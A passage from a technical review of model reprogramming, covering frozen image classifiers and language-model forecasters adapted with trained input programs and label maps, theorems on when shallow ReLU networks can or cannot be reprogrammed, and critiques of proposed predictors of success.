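| Probabilistic, several top labels | Trained | 46.7% | 66.8% | 74.2% |
| Linear readout | Trained together with it | 56.3% | 72.1% | 82.1% |
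| One-pass readout, original picture size | None | 54.7% | 60.7% | 50.8% |
| One-pass readout, enlarged pictures | None | 68.6% | 86.2% | 72.3% |

The first six rows are earlier published results, with programs trained for 200 passes. In these results, the label map mattered more when there were many possible answers. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, accuracy rose from 11.0% with random pairing to 76.7% with a learned readout. On CIFAR-10, which has ten possible answers, the same change added only nine percentage points.

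Li and colleagues emphasise the last row, where a readout with no trained program beats the best earlier average by 12 points. But the pictures in that comparison also differ in size. The earlier methods put each picture at its original size in the middle of the network's input, so a CIFAR-10 photograph filled 32 of 224 pixels in each direction, while the new method enlarged it to 192. When Li and colleagues used the original sizes, their average fell to 54.7%, slightly below the 56.3% for a program and readout trained together, and their method did worse on CIFAR-10 than every earlier one.

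The 86.2% on CIFAR-10 depends on larger pictures, so it isn't evidence that the 2018 frames were limited mainly by a weak label map. Those frames also surrounded very small pictures, which may have lowered their accuracy more than the label map did.

Even at the original sizes, the one-pass readout, which trains no program, beat the jointly trained program and readout on seven of the 12 tasks. Four of its five losses were on traffic signs, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, where the pictures are often tiny. Part of a frame's usual benefit may therefore come from compensating for pictures presented at an unfamiliar scale.

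In another test, every method enlarged the pictures to fill the input, and any program was a faint pattern laid over them. The one-pass readout averaged 69.1%, against 60.8% for a program and readout trained together. On CIFAR-10 the scores were 86.9% and 71.7%. A program can always be left blank, so the best combination of program and readout is at least as good as the best readout alone. The lower score must come from the training, which produced a worse wrapper than the one-pass readout alone. In one such case, longer training kept lowering the loss on the training pictures without improving accuracy on held-out ones.

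They also tried training a program for 20 passes after fitting the readout. With ResNet-18 and enlarged pictures, this raised the 12-task average only from 68.6% to 69.3%. With CLIP and 16 training pictures per answer, the readout alone averaged 77.2% over 11 tasks and four versions of the network, and adding a program lowered the average to 77.0%. An earlier method with trained programs averaged 71.4%.

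These results show that the source network computes useful features, but they don't show that an input pattern can redirect its computation. A linear classifier reaches about 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from raw pixels and 86.2% from ResNet-18's outputs, and that improvement requires only the network's ordinary response to a photograph.

### Why house numbers need a program

SVHN is the clearest exception. The one-pass readout lost to the earlier trained program and readout by 72.3% to 82.1% with ResNet-18. The gap was far wider with ResNeXt, a larger network trained on Instagram photographs, at 56.5% to 85.7%. Li and colleagues therefore kept the readout fixed and trained only the program:

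| SVHN accuracy | ResNet-18, border | ResNeXt, border | ResNet-18, overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass readout, no program | 72.3% | 56.5% | 60.6% |
| Same readout, program trained | 76.0% | 63.3% | 83.4% |
| Program trained, readout updated | 77.0% | 68.6% | 84.7% |
| Earlier program and readout, 200 passes | 82.1% | 85.7% | 83.7% |

In the last column, an overlaid pattern added 22.8 points without any change to the readout. The smaller gains in the other two columns may be due to the size of the program. Enlarged pictures leave a border only 16 pixels wide, with 39,936 adjustable numbers, while an original-sized digit leaves room for 147,456. After 20 passes of program training, ResNeXt reached 81.2% with small digits and a wide border, but 68.6% with large digits and a narrow border.

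A readout can only use distinctions that reach the output scores. Training a network to name objects strongly encourages it to score dogs and ships differently, but not so much a 3 and a 5. A program can change which distinctions reach the scores.

The small XOR network works this way. It gives the same output when neither input is 1 and when both are 1, so no label map can separate those cases until the program sets p2 to −1.

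ResNeXt's results fit this explanation. Without a program, its output scores were much less useful than ResNet-18's for reading house numbers, but with a large trained program it did better. The network seems to have been capable of separating the digits when given the right input, though its ordinary outputs showed little sign of this. The effect was similar but smaller for traffic signs, where an overlay raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 75.9% to 84.5%.

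SVHN is therefore better evidence for reprogramming than the tasks with higher scores. However, it lacks a comparison with an untrained network using the same wrapper, which would show whether the original training on photographs helped at all with reading house numbers.

### Removing a language model from a forecaster

Some wrappers are complex enough to work without a source network. The most direct tests of this come from forecasting, which means predicting the next readings in a series, such as a city's electricity use, from several hundred past ones.

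*Time-LLM* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds a forecaster around a frozen language model, Llama-7B. The wrapper rescales the series, cuts it into short stretches and converts each stretch into a vector. An attention layer then rewrites each vector using mixtures of Llama's word vectors. A written prompt describes the data and the task and gives statistics such as the median and the trend. A linear layer converts Llama's output vectors into the forecast. The wrapper has about 6.5 million trainable parameters.

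On eight standard data sets, the squared error of Llama with the wrapper was on average 1.4% lower than that of PatchTST, a specialised forecaster with no language model. With only 5% of the training data, it was over 20% lower. Jin and colleagues attributed this to Llama's ability to recognise patterns and reason. They reported the size and speed of the wrapper without Llama, but did not include its forecasting error in their main results.

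Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, made the missing comparison. They tested Time-LLM and two related methods that train some weights inside the language model. For each method, they trained one version without the language model, one with a single attention layer in its place, and one with a single transformer block in its place.

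In each of 26 comparisons, covering 13 data sets and two measures of error, at least one of the three simpler versions beat Time-LLM. The simpler versions also trained much faster, averaging about two minutes on weather data, compared with 50 hours for Time-LLM.

That count favours the simpler versions, because it compares Time-LLM with the best of the three. Removing Llama without a replacement lowered the error in 16 of the 26 comparisons, raised it in nine and made no difference in one. The results also rest on the researchers' rerun of Time-LLM, which did worse than the published version. On one data set, the weekly share of patients with flu-like illness, the rerun's squared error was 41% higher than the published figure. The simpler versions would have lost on six of the eight standard data sets if they had been compared with the originally published errors.

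Tan and colleagues also compared weights trained on language with random weights, using one of the other two methods. They concluded that language training was unnecessary, mainly because a network trained from random weights had the lowest error most often. But the relevant comparison for reprogramming is between frozen networks, and there the weights trained on language gave lower errors than random ones in 14 of 16 cases, though by at most about 3%.

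### The replies of 2026

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, argued that the earlier tests were too small and too uniform. They trained forecasters on 55 data sets together and tested them on ten of those and on seven unseen ones. One version used a frozen GPT-2, which they compared with a frozen random GPT-2 and with no language model at all. By mean absolute error, the results were:

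| Comparison | Wins on 10 familiar data sets | Wins on 7 unseen data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Language-trained GPT-2 against random GPT-2 | 10 | 6 |
| No language model against random GPT-2 | 10 | 7 |
| Language-trained GPT-2 against no language model | 6 | 6 |

The second row shows that an untrained network can be too weak a control on its own. A frozen random transformer did worse than no transformer at all, apparently because the wrapper had to undo its scrambling of the data. The third row is a harder test, and the language-trained model still did better 12 of 17 times, with errors up to 31% lower on the unseen data sets.

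Removing GPT-2 may also leave a forecaster that is too small for so much varied data. The researchers also tested a version that avoids this problem by training all of a randomly initialised GPT-2 on the forecasting data. The frozen language model had lower errors than that version on 15 of the 17 data sets, although the two used different input layers.

The written prompt identifies the data set a series comes from and gives statistics about it. Qiu and colleagues found that forecasts got noticeably worse without the prompt, especially on unseen data. A forecaster with no language model presumably can't use the prompt, so some of GPT-2's advantage may come from that information rather than from skill with numbers.

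Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, found a benefit from language training without relying on written descriptions. They divided numerical values into 1,024 bins and gave each bin a token in the language model Qwen3-0.6B. When they trained only the input and output layers, the model reached a given error in less than half as many training steps as a randomly initialized network in which they trained every weight. This is evidence that language training gives the model something useful for forecasting, but they didn't test a version without the network, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the forecasting the outer layers could do alone.

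*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey from August 2026, calls the evidence mixed and warns that removing a language model while also changing the preprocessing or the tuning effort amounts to testing a different system. On the evidence so far, a frozen language model probably helps when the training data are varied and the new series are unfamiliar, but it adds nothing on several standard data sets. In Qiu and colleagues' own results, forecasts were better without the language model for electricity use, road traffic and two of the four sets of electrical transformer readings.

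### Controls for a convincing demonstration

To credit a source network with an ability, researchers need to rule out the other places it could have come from. That takes several comparisons:

- **No source network.** The wrapper should run without the network, with the same data and tuning effort. Where that is impossible, a small trained model comparable to the wrapper can stand in.
- **An untrained source network.** Its internal values need a sensible scale, and the test needs several sets of random weights.
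- **No program.** A linear readout of the network's ordinary outputs measures what was already there. The same readout applied to the raw input measures what a linear rule can do by itself.
- **A fixed label map.** If a trained program still succeeds, nothing after the network has learned the task.
- **Matched conditions.** Picture size, training data and length of search should be the same throughout, with repeated searches to show how often training fails.
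- **New test examples.** Unlike the 2018 counting pictures, they should not have appeared in training.

Of the experiments with narrow or unrelated source networks, the splice-junction test by Neekhara and colleagues comes closest to meeting these requirements. Its main weakness is that two of the untrained networks may have failed only because of their normalisation settings.

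## Proofs that reprogramming can succeed or must fail

For small enough networks, a proof can settle whether a failed search missed a good program or there was none to find. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, the source of the corrected experiments on untrained networks, also contains the first theorems on the subject, one about networks with random weights and one about networks after very long training. Both concern networks with one hidden layer, that is, one layer between input and output:

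```
N(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + a₂·ReLU(w₂·x) + … + a_k·ReLU(w_k·x)
```

Here x is a list of d input values, k is the width (the number of hidden units), w_j·x is the sum of the inputs weighted by unit j's weights w_j, and a_j is that unit's weight in the output. The sign of N(x) determines which of the two answers the network gives.

The program p is a list of d constants added to the input. Unit j then receives w_j·x + w_j·p, so the program gives it a bias of w_j·p. The network has no other biases.

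### Two noisy corners

The new task uses pictures with d pixels, each either +1 or −1. It is built from any pattern c and its negative, −c, which are opposite corners of a d-dimensional cube if each pixel is one dimension. Every "yes" picture starts as c and every "no" picture as −c, and then each pixel flips with probability 1/2 − τ. The pictures therefore have no noise when τ is 1/2 and are almost entirely noise when τ is near zero. Englert and Lazić chose this task because most pixels in MNIST digits are close to fully black or fully white.

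The task is easy for anyone who knows c. With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.05, each pixel of a yes picture matches c with probability 55%. The number of matches averages 5,500 with a standard deviation of about 50, so it practically never falls below 5,000. Counting matches is a linear rule, but it is difficult to get a network to apply it when the network's weights are unrelated to c.

### Building a program for random weights

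In the first theorem, the input weights are random numbers from a normal distribution, and each a_j is equally likely to be positive or negative, always with the same size. Some units then happen to suit the task and others work against it:

| Output weight | Responds more to | Effect | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | c | Raises the output for yes pictures | Helpful |
| Negative | −c | Lowers the output for no pictures | Helpful |
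| Positive | −c | Raises the output for no pictures | Unhelpful |
| Negative | c | Lowers the output for yes pictures | Unhelpful |

Unit j is helpful if a_j·(w_j·c) is positive. About half the units are helpful, and without a program the helpful and unhelpful units cancel on average, so the expected accuracy is 50%.

To leave the helpful units unchanged and switch off the rest, Englert and Lazić look for a program p that gives every helpful unit a bias of 0 and every unhelpful one a bias of −√(d/k⁻), where k⁻ is the number of unhelpful units. Each unit gives one equation, "w_j·p equals the desired bias", so there are k equations in d unknowns, the entries of p. If k is at most d, then with probability 1 the random weight lists are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), so the equations can't contradict one another and a solution exists. If k is larger than d, there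 is usually no solution.

A network with three pixels and three units is small enough to solve by hand. Let c be (1, 1, 1):

| Unit | Input weights | Output weight | w·c | Type | Desired bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | +1 | 2 | Helpful | 0 |
| B | 0, −1, −1 | −1 | −2 | Helpful | 0 |
| C | −1, 0, −2 | +1 | −3 | Unhelpful | −3 |

The program (1, −1, 1) produces exactly these biases. Without the program, the no picture (−1, −1, −1) gets −2 from unit B and +3 from unit C, so the total is +1, which is wrong. With it, unit C outputs zero and the total is −2. The yes picture gives +2 with or without the program. Three units tolerate little noise, though, and four of the six pictures with one flipped pixel give an output of exactly zero.

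### How large the network must be

The theorem describes what happens as d grows. Let ρ be the length of the picture as a vector, which is √d if the pixels are ±1 and less if the picture is fainter. Suppose that the width k grows like d^α, that ρ grows no faster than d^β, and that 1/τ grows without limit but no faster than d^γ, where all three exponents are between 0 and 1. The expected accuracy then approaches 100% if

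```
β < 1 − α/2     and     γ < α/2
```

The condition on β keeps the unhelpful units switched off. Their bias is about −√(2d/k), and a picture typically changes a unit's total by about ρ/√d, so they stay off if ρ is well below d/√k. The condition on γ keeps noise from overwhelming the helpful units' combined push towards the right answer. That push grows like kτ and its random variation like √k, so √k has to outgrow 1/τ. Wider networks can therefore handle noisier tasks, but only if the pictures are fainter relative to the program.

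With τ = 0.05, the constants in the proof require a width of more than a million before the theorem guarantees 90% accuracy. Most of this requirement seems to come from loose bounds in the proof. With 10,000 pixels of ±1 and only 2,500 hidden units, the average total from the helpful units is already about two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 98%.

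Englert and Lazić show that the helpful units in the reprogrammed network together approximately compute the match between the picture and c, which is just the linear rule again. Building the program requires knowing both c and all the weights. The random network has many arbitrary units, and the program uses the ones that suit the task. The theorem gives no reason to expect success on tasks that a linear rule can't solve.

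Englert and Lazić prove a similar result beyond black and white pixels, for two overlapping clouds of points with normally distributed noise.

### How long training removes the choice

The second theorem is about a network trained on "orthogonally separable" data. This means that if you multiply two training examples entry by entry and add up the results, the sum is positive when the examples belong to the same class and zero or negative when they don't. The restriction is severe. If pixel values are never negative, for instance, two pictures from different classes can't have any lit pixels in common. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, make a slightly stricter assumption, which they admit is strong, but report that simple real data satisfy it approximately.

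Training here means gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, run forever. At the start, the length of each unit's input weight vector equals the absolute value of its output weight. At least one unit with a positive output weight must respond to a yes example, and at least one with a negative output weight must respond to a no example.

From such a start, no output weight ever changes sign. For a unit with a positive output weight, training adds a multiple of each yes example the unit responds to to its input weights, and subtracts a multiple of each no example it responds to. On orthogonally separable data, these changes never lower the unit's total for any yes example or raise it for any no example. Training therefore never raises the total for one yes example by lowering it for another, a trade-off that might have led different units to specialise in different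 examples.

Once the network classifies all the training examples correctly with a small enough loss, earlier theorems show that the weights keep growing and their proportions converge to a solution of a maximum-margin problem, which is to find the smallest weights that separate the classes by a set amount. For these data, every unit with a positive output weight either ends up pointing along v₊, the shortest vector for which v₊·x is at least 1 on all the yes examples, or becomes negligible relative to the others. The units with negative output weights behave the same way along v₋, the corresponding vector for the no examples. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) had already proved that all such solutions that use both kinds of unit compute the same function.

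Earlier proofs of the collapse, including the one in *The Convex Geometry of Backpropagation* (2021), required initial weights close to zero. Englert and Lazić removed that condition. Min and colleagues kept it but extended the result to more than two classes. In their account, the network's responses to different classes separate early, while the weights are still tiny, and the responses within each class align later.

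### A limit on every program

Apart from its overall scale, the fully trained network is now

```
N(x) = ReLU(v₊·x) − ReLU(v₋·x)
```

however many hidden units it has. Adding a program p gives

```
N(p + x) = ReLU(v₊·x + s) − ReLU(v₋·x + t)     with s = v₊·p and t = v₋·p
```

A program of 10,000 numbers now affects the network only through s and t. The output is positive only if (v₊ − v₋)·x is above t − s, and negative only if it is below. So the program can move the cut-off, t − s, but can't turn the fixed direction v₊ − v₋ towards c. Similarly, a program for the XOR network without its ReLUs could only move the cut-off.

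Let φ be the angle between v₊ − v₋ and c. Let m be the label map, which is +1 if a positive output means yes and −1 if it means no. If m·cos φ is below zero, then for every program

```
accuracy ≤ 1/2 + 1/2·exp(−2dτ²cos²φ)
```

The condition means that, under this label map, the new task's "yes" pictures tend to lie on the side that the network classifies as "no". To see why no program can correct this, take m = +1. If s is at most t, the network can get a "yes" picture right only when (v₊ − v₋)·x is above zero, and noise makes this happen with probability at most exp(−2dτ²cos²φ). If s is at least t, the same bound holds for "no" pictures. In either case, the network gets nearly all of one class wrong and can at best get all of the other class right.

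With d = 10,000, τ = 0.05, cos φ = −0.5 and m = +1, the exponent is −2 × 10,000 × 0.0025 × 0.25 = −12.5. The exponential is about 0.0000037, so no program can be more than 50.0002% accurate, which is barely better than guessing. Counting solves the same task almost perfectly, and a random network with 2,500 units would probably have a program that is about 98% accurate.

The bound depends strongly on cos φ. A random pattern c is nearly at right angles to v₊ − v₋, and with 10,000 pixels the cosine of the angle between them is typically around 0.01 in size. The exponent is then only −0.005 and the bound is 99.75%, which rules out very little.

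Programs should still fail on such tasks, although Englert and Lazić don't discuss this case. The network can still use only one direction to separate the classes. The class averages are about 0.2 standard deviations apart along that direction, so even the best cut-off gets only about 54% right under either label map.

### Choosing the label map afterwards

Englert and Lazić state that choosing a different label map in advance doesn't solve the problem. Any fixed map fails on the tasks that point the wrong way. But unless cos φ is exactly zero, the condition for failure holds for only one of the two maps, so someone who sees the task first can pick the other.

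In the worked example, setting m to −1 takes the task outside the theorem, and a good program does exist. It raises s and t by the same large amount, so that both ReLUs stay active and the output is simply (v₊ − v₋)·x. Read in reverse, this is right for more than 99.999% of pictures. (If v₊ and v₋ point in exactly opposite directions, the network does as well without a program.)

An attacker can easily swap the two answers, so I would not treat the near-50% figure as a general defence. The more lasting effect of training is that the network can be fitted only to patterns c fairly close to its own direction or to the reverse of it, whereas the random network could be fitted to any pattern.

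### Random networks with freely chosen biases

Englert and Lazić use the program to set biases. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) studied training the hidden biases directly. They took a network with one hidden layer, froze all its weights at random values from a fixed range, and proved that training only the hidden biases is enough to approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. For any desired accuracy and any small probability of failure, some finite width is sufficient.

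The proof uses the same trick of switching units off. A classical theorem guarantees that some ordinary network approximates the desired function. A wide enough random network almost certainly contains units whose weights and biases nearly match those of the ordinary network, and very negative biases switch off all the other units.

Because the proof relies on finding matches by luck, it requires 8.34 trillion hidden units to imitate a network with one input, three hidden units and one output. That figure is for matching each weight and bias to within 0.05, with a 10% chance of failure. Williams and colleagues call it a massive overestimate of what is necessary and treat the theorem purely as a proof of existence.

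Their experiments needed far fewer. A random network with 32,000 hidden units learned seven image tasks, including digits, clothing and several scripts, with a separate set of biases for each. On most tasks it did about as well as a fully trained network of the same size, which had about 25 million adjustable numbers instead of 32,000. In a test on MNIST with 10,000 units, learning the biases gave 93.4% accuracy, and learning only which units to keep gave 91.9% with fewer than half left on.

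However, small networks don't always suffice for simple functions. He, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks*, cite a result for random networks in which only the output weights are trained. Imitating even a single ReLU unit can require either the number of random units or the size of the output weights to grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

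### Why a program has less freedom

The theorem of Williams and colleagues doesn't carry over to reprogramming, because a program can't set each bias separately. The bias of unit j is w_j·p, so all k biases depend on the same d numbers in p. If k is at most d and the weight vectors w_j are linearly independent, the program can still produce any combination of biases. If k is larger than d, it can't produce most combinations.

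The extreme case is a network N with one input and a million hidden units. Training the biases adjusts a million numbers, which can shape the output into almost any curve if the weights happen to be suitable. An adversarial program adjusts only one number, p, which is added to the input. The reprogrammed network therefore computes N(x + p), which is the original curve N(x) shifted sideways.

The same is true with more inputs. Adding a program to the whole picture shifts the fixed function without changing its shape. A frame holds some inputs constant, which selects a slice of that function and leaves only the border's numbers to adjust.

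The two positive theorems therefore have conflicting width requirements. Approximating an arbitrary function to high accuracy may take a width far greater than the number of inputs, but Englert and Lazić's construction requires the width to be no greater than that number. For a fixed number of inputs, a program has full control only over networks of limited width, which can't approximate every continuous function to arbitrary accuracy.

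### Deep networks and programs found by gradient descent

Nearly all the source networks in the experiments have many layers, and none of these theorems covers them. In a deep network, a program directly sets biases only in the first layer. It affects later layers through signals that also carry the data, so there is no simple set of equations to solve.

In a convolutional network, a first-layer unit that covers only a small patch in the middle of the digit receives no input from the surrounding frame, so the frame can't change its bias. Information from that patch and the frame first combines in a later layer. The 2018 results therefore depend on a kind of interaction that the proofs don't cover.

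The theorems also cover only networks with random weights and networks trained indefinitely. Real training stops somewhere in between, and real data are rarely orthogonally separable. Englert and Lazić leave for future work an experiment to test whether long training makes reprogramming fail.

The positive theorem constructs its program from the weights and the pattern c, and doesn't show that gradient descent would find that program or an equally good one. The impossibility bound doesn't have this limitation, because it applies to every program, however someone finds it. Theory is further along for ordinary adversarial examples. Englert and Lazić cite a proof that, in random ReLU networks of any fixed depth, a single gradient step is enough to find a small change to the input that alters the answer.

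The closest result for biases is in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2026), which studies gradient training of the hidden biases in a random network with one hidden layer. As long as no hidden unit switches on or off for any training example, the output depends linearly on the biases, and training amounts to fitting a linear formula by least squares, with the hidden units' on/off patterns as its features.

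Only a small share of units switch in wide networks. When Chaudhari and Moura trained on 30 examples with five inputs each, the share that had switched for a typical example fell from 12.5% with 256 units to 1.4% with 16,384. Gradient descent thus seems to find good biases without silencing most of the network, unlike the construction in Williams and colleagues' proof.

Whether it finds good programs in the same way is an open question. Chaudhari and Moura's limit keeps the number of inputs fixed while the width grows, and a program controls an ever smaller share of the possible bias settings.

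## Theory that tries to predict success

The existence and failure theorems cover networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, researchers have looked for a quantity that distinguishes source networks that can be reprogrammed for a new task from those that can't. The four main attempts use gradients, the distance between old and new data, a kernel matrix, and a count of what the wrapper can do. Such a quantity can predict success only if researchers can calculate it before they train a program.

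### Gradients that agree or cancel

Zheng and colleagues, who ran the AlexNet comparison, start from a blank frame. For training picture i, let g_i be the list of rates at which the loss changes as each frame pixel gets brighter, and let g be the average of these lists over all pictures. If the loss changed linearly with the frame δ, it would be

```
average loss(δ) ≈ average loss(blank frame) + δ·g
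```

Each frame pixel can take any value from −1 to 1. The loss falls most if every pixel goes to the end of its range opposite in sign to its entry in g. Pixel j then lowers the loss by |g_j|, so

```
predicted loss reduction = |g_1| + |g_2| + … + |g_d| = ‖g‖₁
```

The reduction is large if the frame has many pixels and the gradients of different pictures don't cancel. Zheng and colleagues measure cancelling with the ratio

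```
r = ‖g‖₁ / (average of ‖g_i‖₁)
```

Suppose two pictures share a frame of two pixels. If their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5) and r is 1. Each picture's loss depends on a different pixel, so one frame can lower both losses. If the gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the average is (1, 0) and r is 0.5, because any change to the second pixel lowers one picture's loss and raises the other's.

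Zheng and colleagues state that r is 1 whenever the gradients are at right angles, and they consider right angles likely when there are many pixels. The second pair of gradients is also at right angles, so this condition isn't enough to make r equal 1. The gradients must also not have opposite signs at any pixel. If n pictures have unrelated gradients with random entries in every pixel, r is about 1/√n, regardless of the frame's size.

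They measured r before and after training the frame on each of their 14 tasks. These are the AlexNet results for the two sets of numerals:

| Original training | New task | Accuracy | r before | r after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese numerals | 97.2% | 19.3% | 19.4% |
| ImageNet | MNIST | 90.1% | 29.0% | 18.8% |
| MNIST | Chinese numerals | 49.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% |
| Chinese numerals | MNIST | 21.8% | 92.1% | 5.3% |
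| None | Chinese numerals | 28.7% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| None | MNIST | 20.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |

Across the 14 tasks, r after training correlates strongly with accuracy (0.98). The correlation between r before training and accuracy is not statistically significant, mostly because of two networks trained on Chinese numerals, AlexNet and the small CWNet. Both had r above 92% before training, but both failed on MNIST. Without them, accuracy does tend to rise with r before training, but a forecast needs to predict failures like these.

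A likely reason for the 92% is that a network with a blank frame gives most of the new pictures the same label. If every digit gets the label "Chinese one", lowering that label's score reduces the loss for nine digits in ten, so their gradients align. Lowering the score reduces this bias but doesn't help the network tell the digits apart. The same can happen in a linear network, where ‖g‖₁ may be large although a program can only shift the cut-offs. Reprogramming depends on nonlinearity, which the linear approximation leaves out.

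The other term in the approximation, the loss with a blank frame, predicts success no better. The AlexNet trained on ImageNet labelled 2.5% of the Chinese numerals correctly without a trained frame and 97.2% with one.

In *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, Englert and Lazić object that the correlation after training is unsurprising and that it is unclear how to use it to predict success. Success itself could also raise r. A picture that the network classifies correctly and confidently has a gradient close to zero, so the pictures it still gets wrong dominate both averages in the ratio. If those pictures' gradients are unrelated, r will be about 1/√20, or 22%, when 20 pictures out of 1,000 are still wrong, and about 3% when all 1,000 are. The measured values run from 3% to 21%, so much of the correlation may be a by-product of accuracy.

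The relation between r and accuracy is also weaker when the frame size varies. With a small frame, the AlexNet trained on ImageNet classified 76.5% of the MNIST digits correctly, and r was 7% after training. With a full-sized frame, CWNet, trained on MNIST, classified only 45.3% of the Chinese numerals correctly, although r was higher, at 14%.

### The distance between old and new data

Yang and colleagues proved a bound for their speech network, Voice2Series. In the form that Chen gives, it is

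```
error on new task ≤ error on original task + 2√K · W
```

The error is the average distance between the network's list of probabilities and the correct answer, written as a list with 1 for the right label and 0 for the rest. It can't exceed √2, or about 1.41. K is the number of source labels. W is the Wasserstein distance between two sets of points, one for the original data and one for the new data with the program added. Each point is the list of scores that the network computes for one input before the softmax. W is the smallest average distance that the points in one set would have to move to match the other set.

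The bound assumes a one-to-one label map. Chen reads it as showing that reprogramming works better when the source network is good at its original task and the program makes the new data resemble the original data inside the network. As evidence, he cites Yang and colleagues' finding that W falls while the program trains. This finding is consistent with the bound, but it doesn't test whether W can be used to predict which source networks will work well.

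The bound is a weak guarantee. With the speech network's 35 labels, 2√K is about 11.8, so the bound rules nothing out unless W is below 0.12. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, W would have to be below 0.023. Scores before the softmax often differ by whole units, so the two clouds of scores would have to coincide almost exactly for the bound to rule anything out.

More basically, W ignores which answer belongs to which point. Suppose a speech network recognises "yes" and "no" perfectly, and a program sends every healthy heartbeat to the region for "no" and every unhealthy one to the region for "yes". The label map pairs "yes" with healthy. If the two kinds are equally common in both data sets, the clouds can coincide exactly, making W zero. The original error is also zero, yet every answer is wrong. Swapping the labels would fix this case. But if half the heartbeats of each kind go to each region,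 W is still zero and no label map does better than guessing. The inequality therefore requires a further condition tying the new answers to the source labels.

A small W isn't necessary for success either. For a photograph classifier to classify DNA, its scores for the three kinds of sequence must differ from one another, but they don't have to resemble its scores for photographs.

### A kernel for the wrapper

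*Model Reprogramming Demystified* (Chung, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses the neural tangent kernel, a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. It treats two pictures as similar if a small training step on one also changes the network's output for the other. To calculate it, one lists how fast the output for each picture changes with each trainable number, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. In reprogramming, the trainable numbers are those of the wrapper.

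The values for every pair of training pictures form a matrix. Its eigenvalues measure how easily training can produce different patterns of answers. For two pictures that the wrapped network treats almost alike, the matrix might be

```
1.00   0.99
0.99   1.00
```

One eigenvalue is 1.99, for moving both outputs in the same direction, and the other is 0.01, for moving them apart. Training can easily raise both outputs but can hardly separate them. Chung and colleagues show that

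```
training error ≤ (average squared size of the correct answers) · σ / (σ + λ_min)
```

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue and σ is a constant that discourages extreme settings of the trainable numbers. With σ at 0.1, the last factor is 0.91 for these two pictures. If the 0.99s were zeros, λ_min would be 1 and the factor would be 0.09.

The result assumes that the wrapped network is so wide that the kernel barely changes during training. Chung and colleagues also assume that the source network behaves like a kernel method on its original data and that the label map is a linear readout. Under two further conditions, they relate λ_min to the smallest eigenvalue of the source network's own kernel matrix, computed on its original training data. A network that learned its original task well should then do well at the new one. They acknowledge that one of the two conditions can't be checked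 in practice.

The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, is a very demanding measure because it reflects the hardest possible assignment of answers to the training pictures, while the new task needs only one particular assignment. A linear readout of ten scores, without a trainable program, gives the matrix at most ten eigenvalues above zero. With eleven pictures, λ_min is therefore zero and the bound gives no guarantee, even if the readout classifies all eleven correctly.

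The formulas that connect the old task to the new one have the same weakness. For a constant frame, one factor is zero with two or more training pictures, because the frame affects every input in the same way. For a linear readout, another factor is zero when the original training pictures outnumber the source labels. In ordinary cases, the formulas therefore guarantee only that λ_min isn't negative, which is true of every kernel matrix.

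### Deeper networks and a frame that failed

Chung and colleagues tested the theory on networks trained on ImageNet-10, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. They used plain convolutional networks, ResNets and VGG networks, which shrink the picture between groups of convolutional layers. The smallest eigenvalue on the original data rose with depth in all three designs, so according to the theory, deeper networks should have had lower loss on both tasks.

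Chung and colleagues report that this happened for VGG and ResNet, but that the plain networks deviated from it. Some of their CIFAR-10 results follow a different pattern. When the program was a fully connected layer, increasing the networks' depth raised the ResNet's loss on the new task from 1.49 to 1.54 and lowered the plain network's from 2.00 to 1.77. The plain network's loss on the original task also fell.

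With that program, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 38% and 48%. With a frame, it was between 7% and 16%, about the same as guessing. The losses were between 4.7 and 26.6, compared with 2.3 for giving every answer the same probability. Small differences in loss between networks this inaccurate are weak evidence about what makes reprogramming succeed.

The frame may have failed because it was tiny, or because training on ten categories leaves a network with little to reuse. The frame surrounded a 24-pixel-wide picture in a 32-pixel-wide input, which left 1,344 adjustable numbers, compared with more than 265,000 in 2018. The label map may also have been weak. The main text describes it as a linear matrix, but a diagram shows an identity matrix, which would pair the labels one to one without any learning.

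Chung and colleagues also put a frozen CLIP in front of a small convolutional network and trained only the small network on ImageNet-10. Accuracy on framed CIFAR-10 pictures was then 47% to 50%. This fits the idea that broad training matters, since CLIP had learned from a wide range of pictures. But there was no run without a frame, so the experiment doesn't show that the frame redirected anything. CLIP's ordinary response to a photograph may have been enough to produce this accuracy. Going from one layer to four raised accuracy on the original task from 52.4% to 65.4%, but raised accuracy on framed CIFAR-10 pictures only from 46.6% to 48.0%.

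### Counting what a wrapper can express

The learnability analysis by Ye and colleagues, which includes the experiment with rotated digits, starts from the wrapper and covers source networks that return only their top label. For a given set of new pictures, each program makes the network produce a list of source labels. The lists that programs can produce are called reachable patterns. The label map then turns a pattern into a list of answers, called a relabeling.

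The number of distinct answer lists is at most the number of patterns times the largest number of relabelings of any one pattern. In the rotated-digit experiment, four rotations give at most four patterns, and each has at most 1,024 relabelings, since each of the ten digits can mean odd or even. The limit is therefore 4,096. With 3,200 pictures, Ye and colleagues counted 4,090 distinct lists.

A wrapper that can express many answer lists needs more training data, because some lists will fit a small sample by luck. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so with n training pictures,

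```
excess error ≤ η + 9.8·√( [ log(patterns) + log(relabelings) + log(1/δ) ] / n )
```

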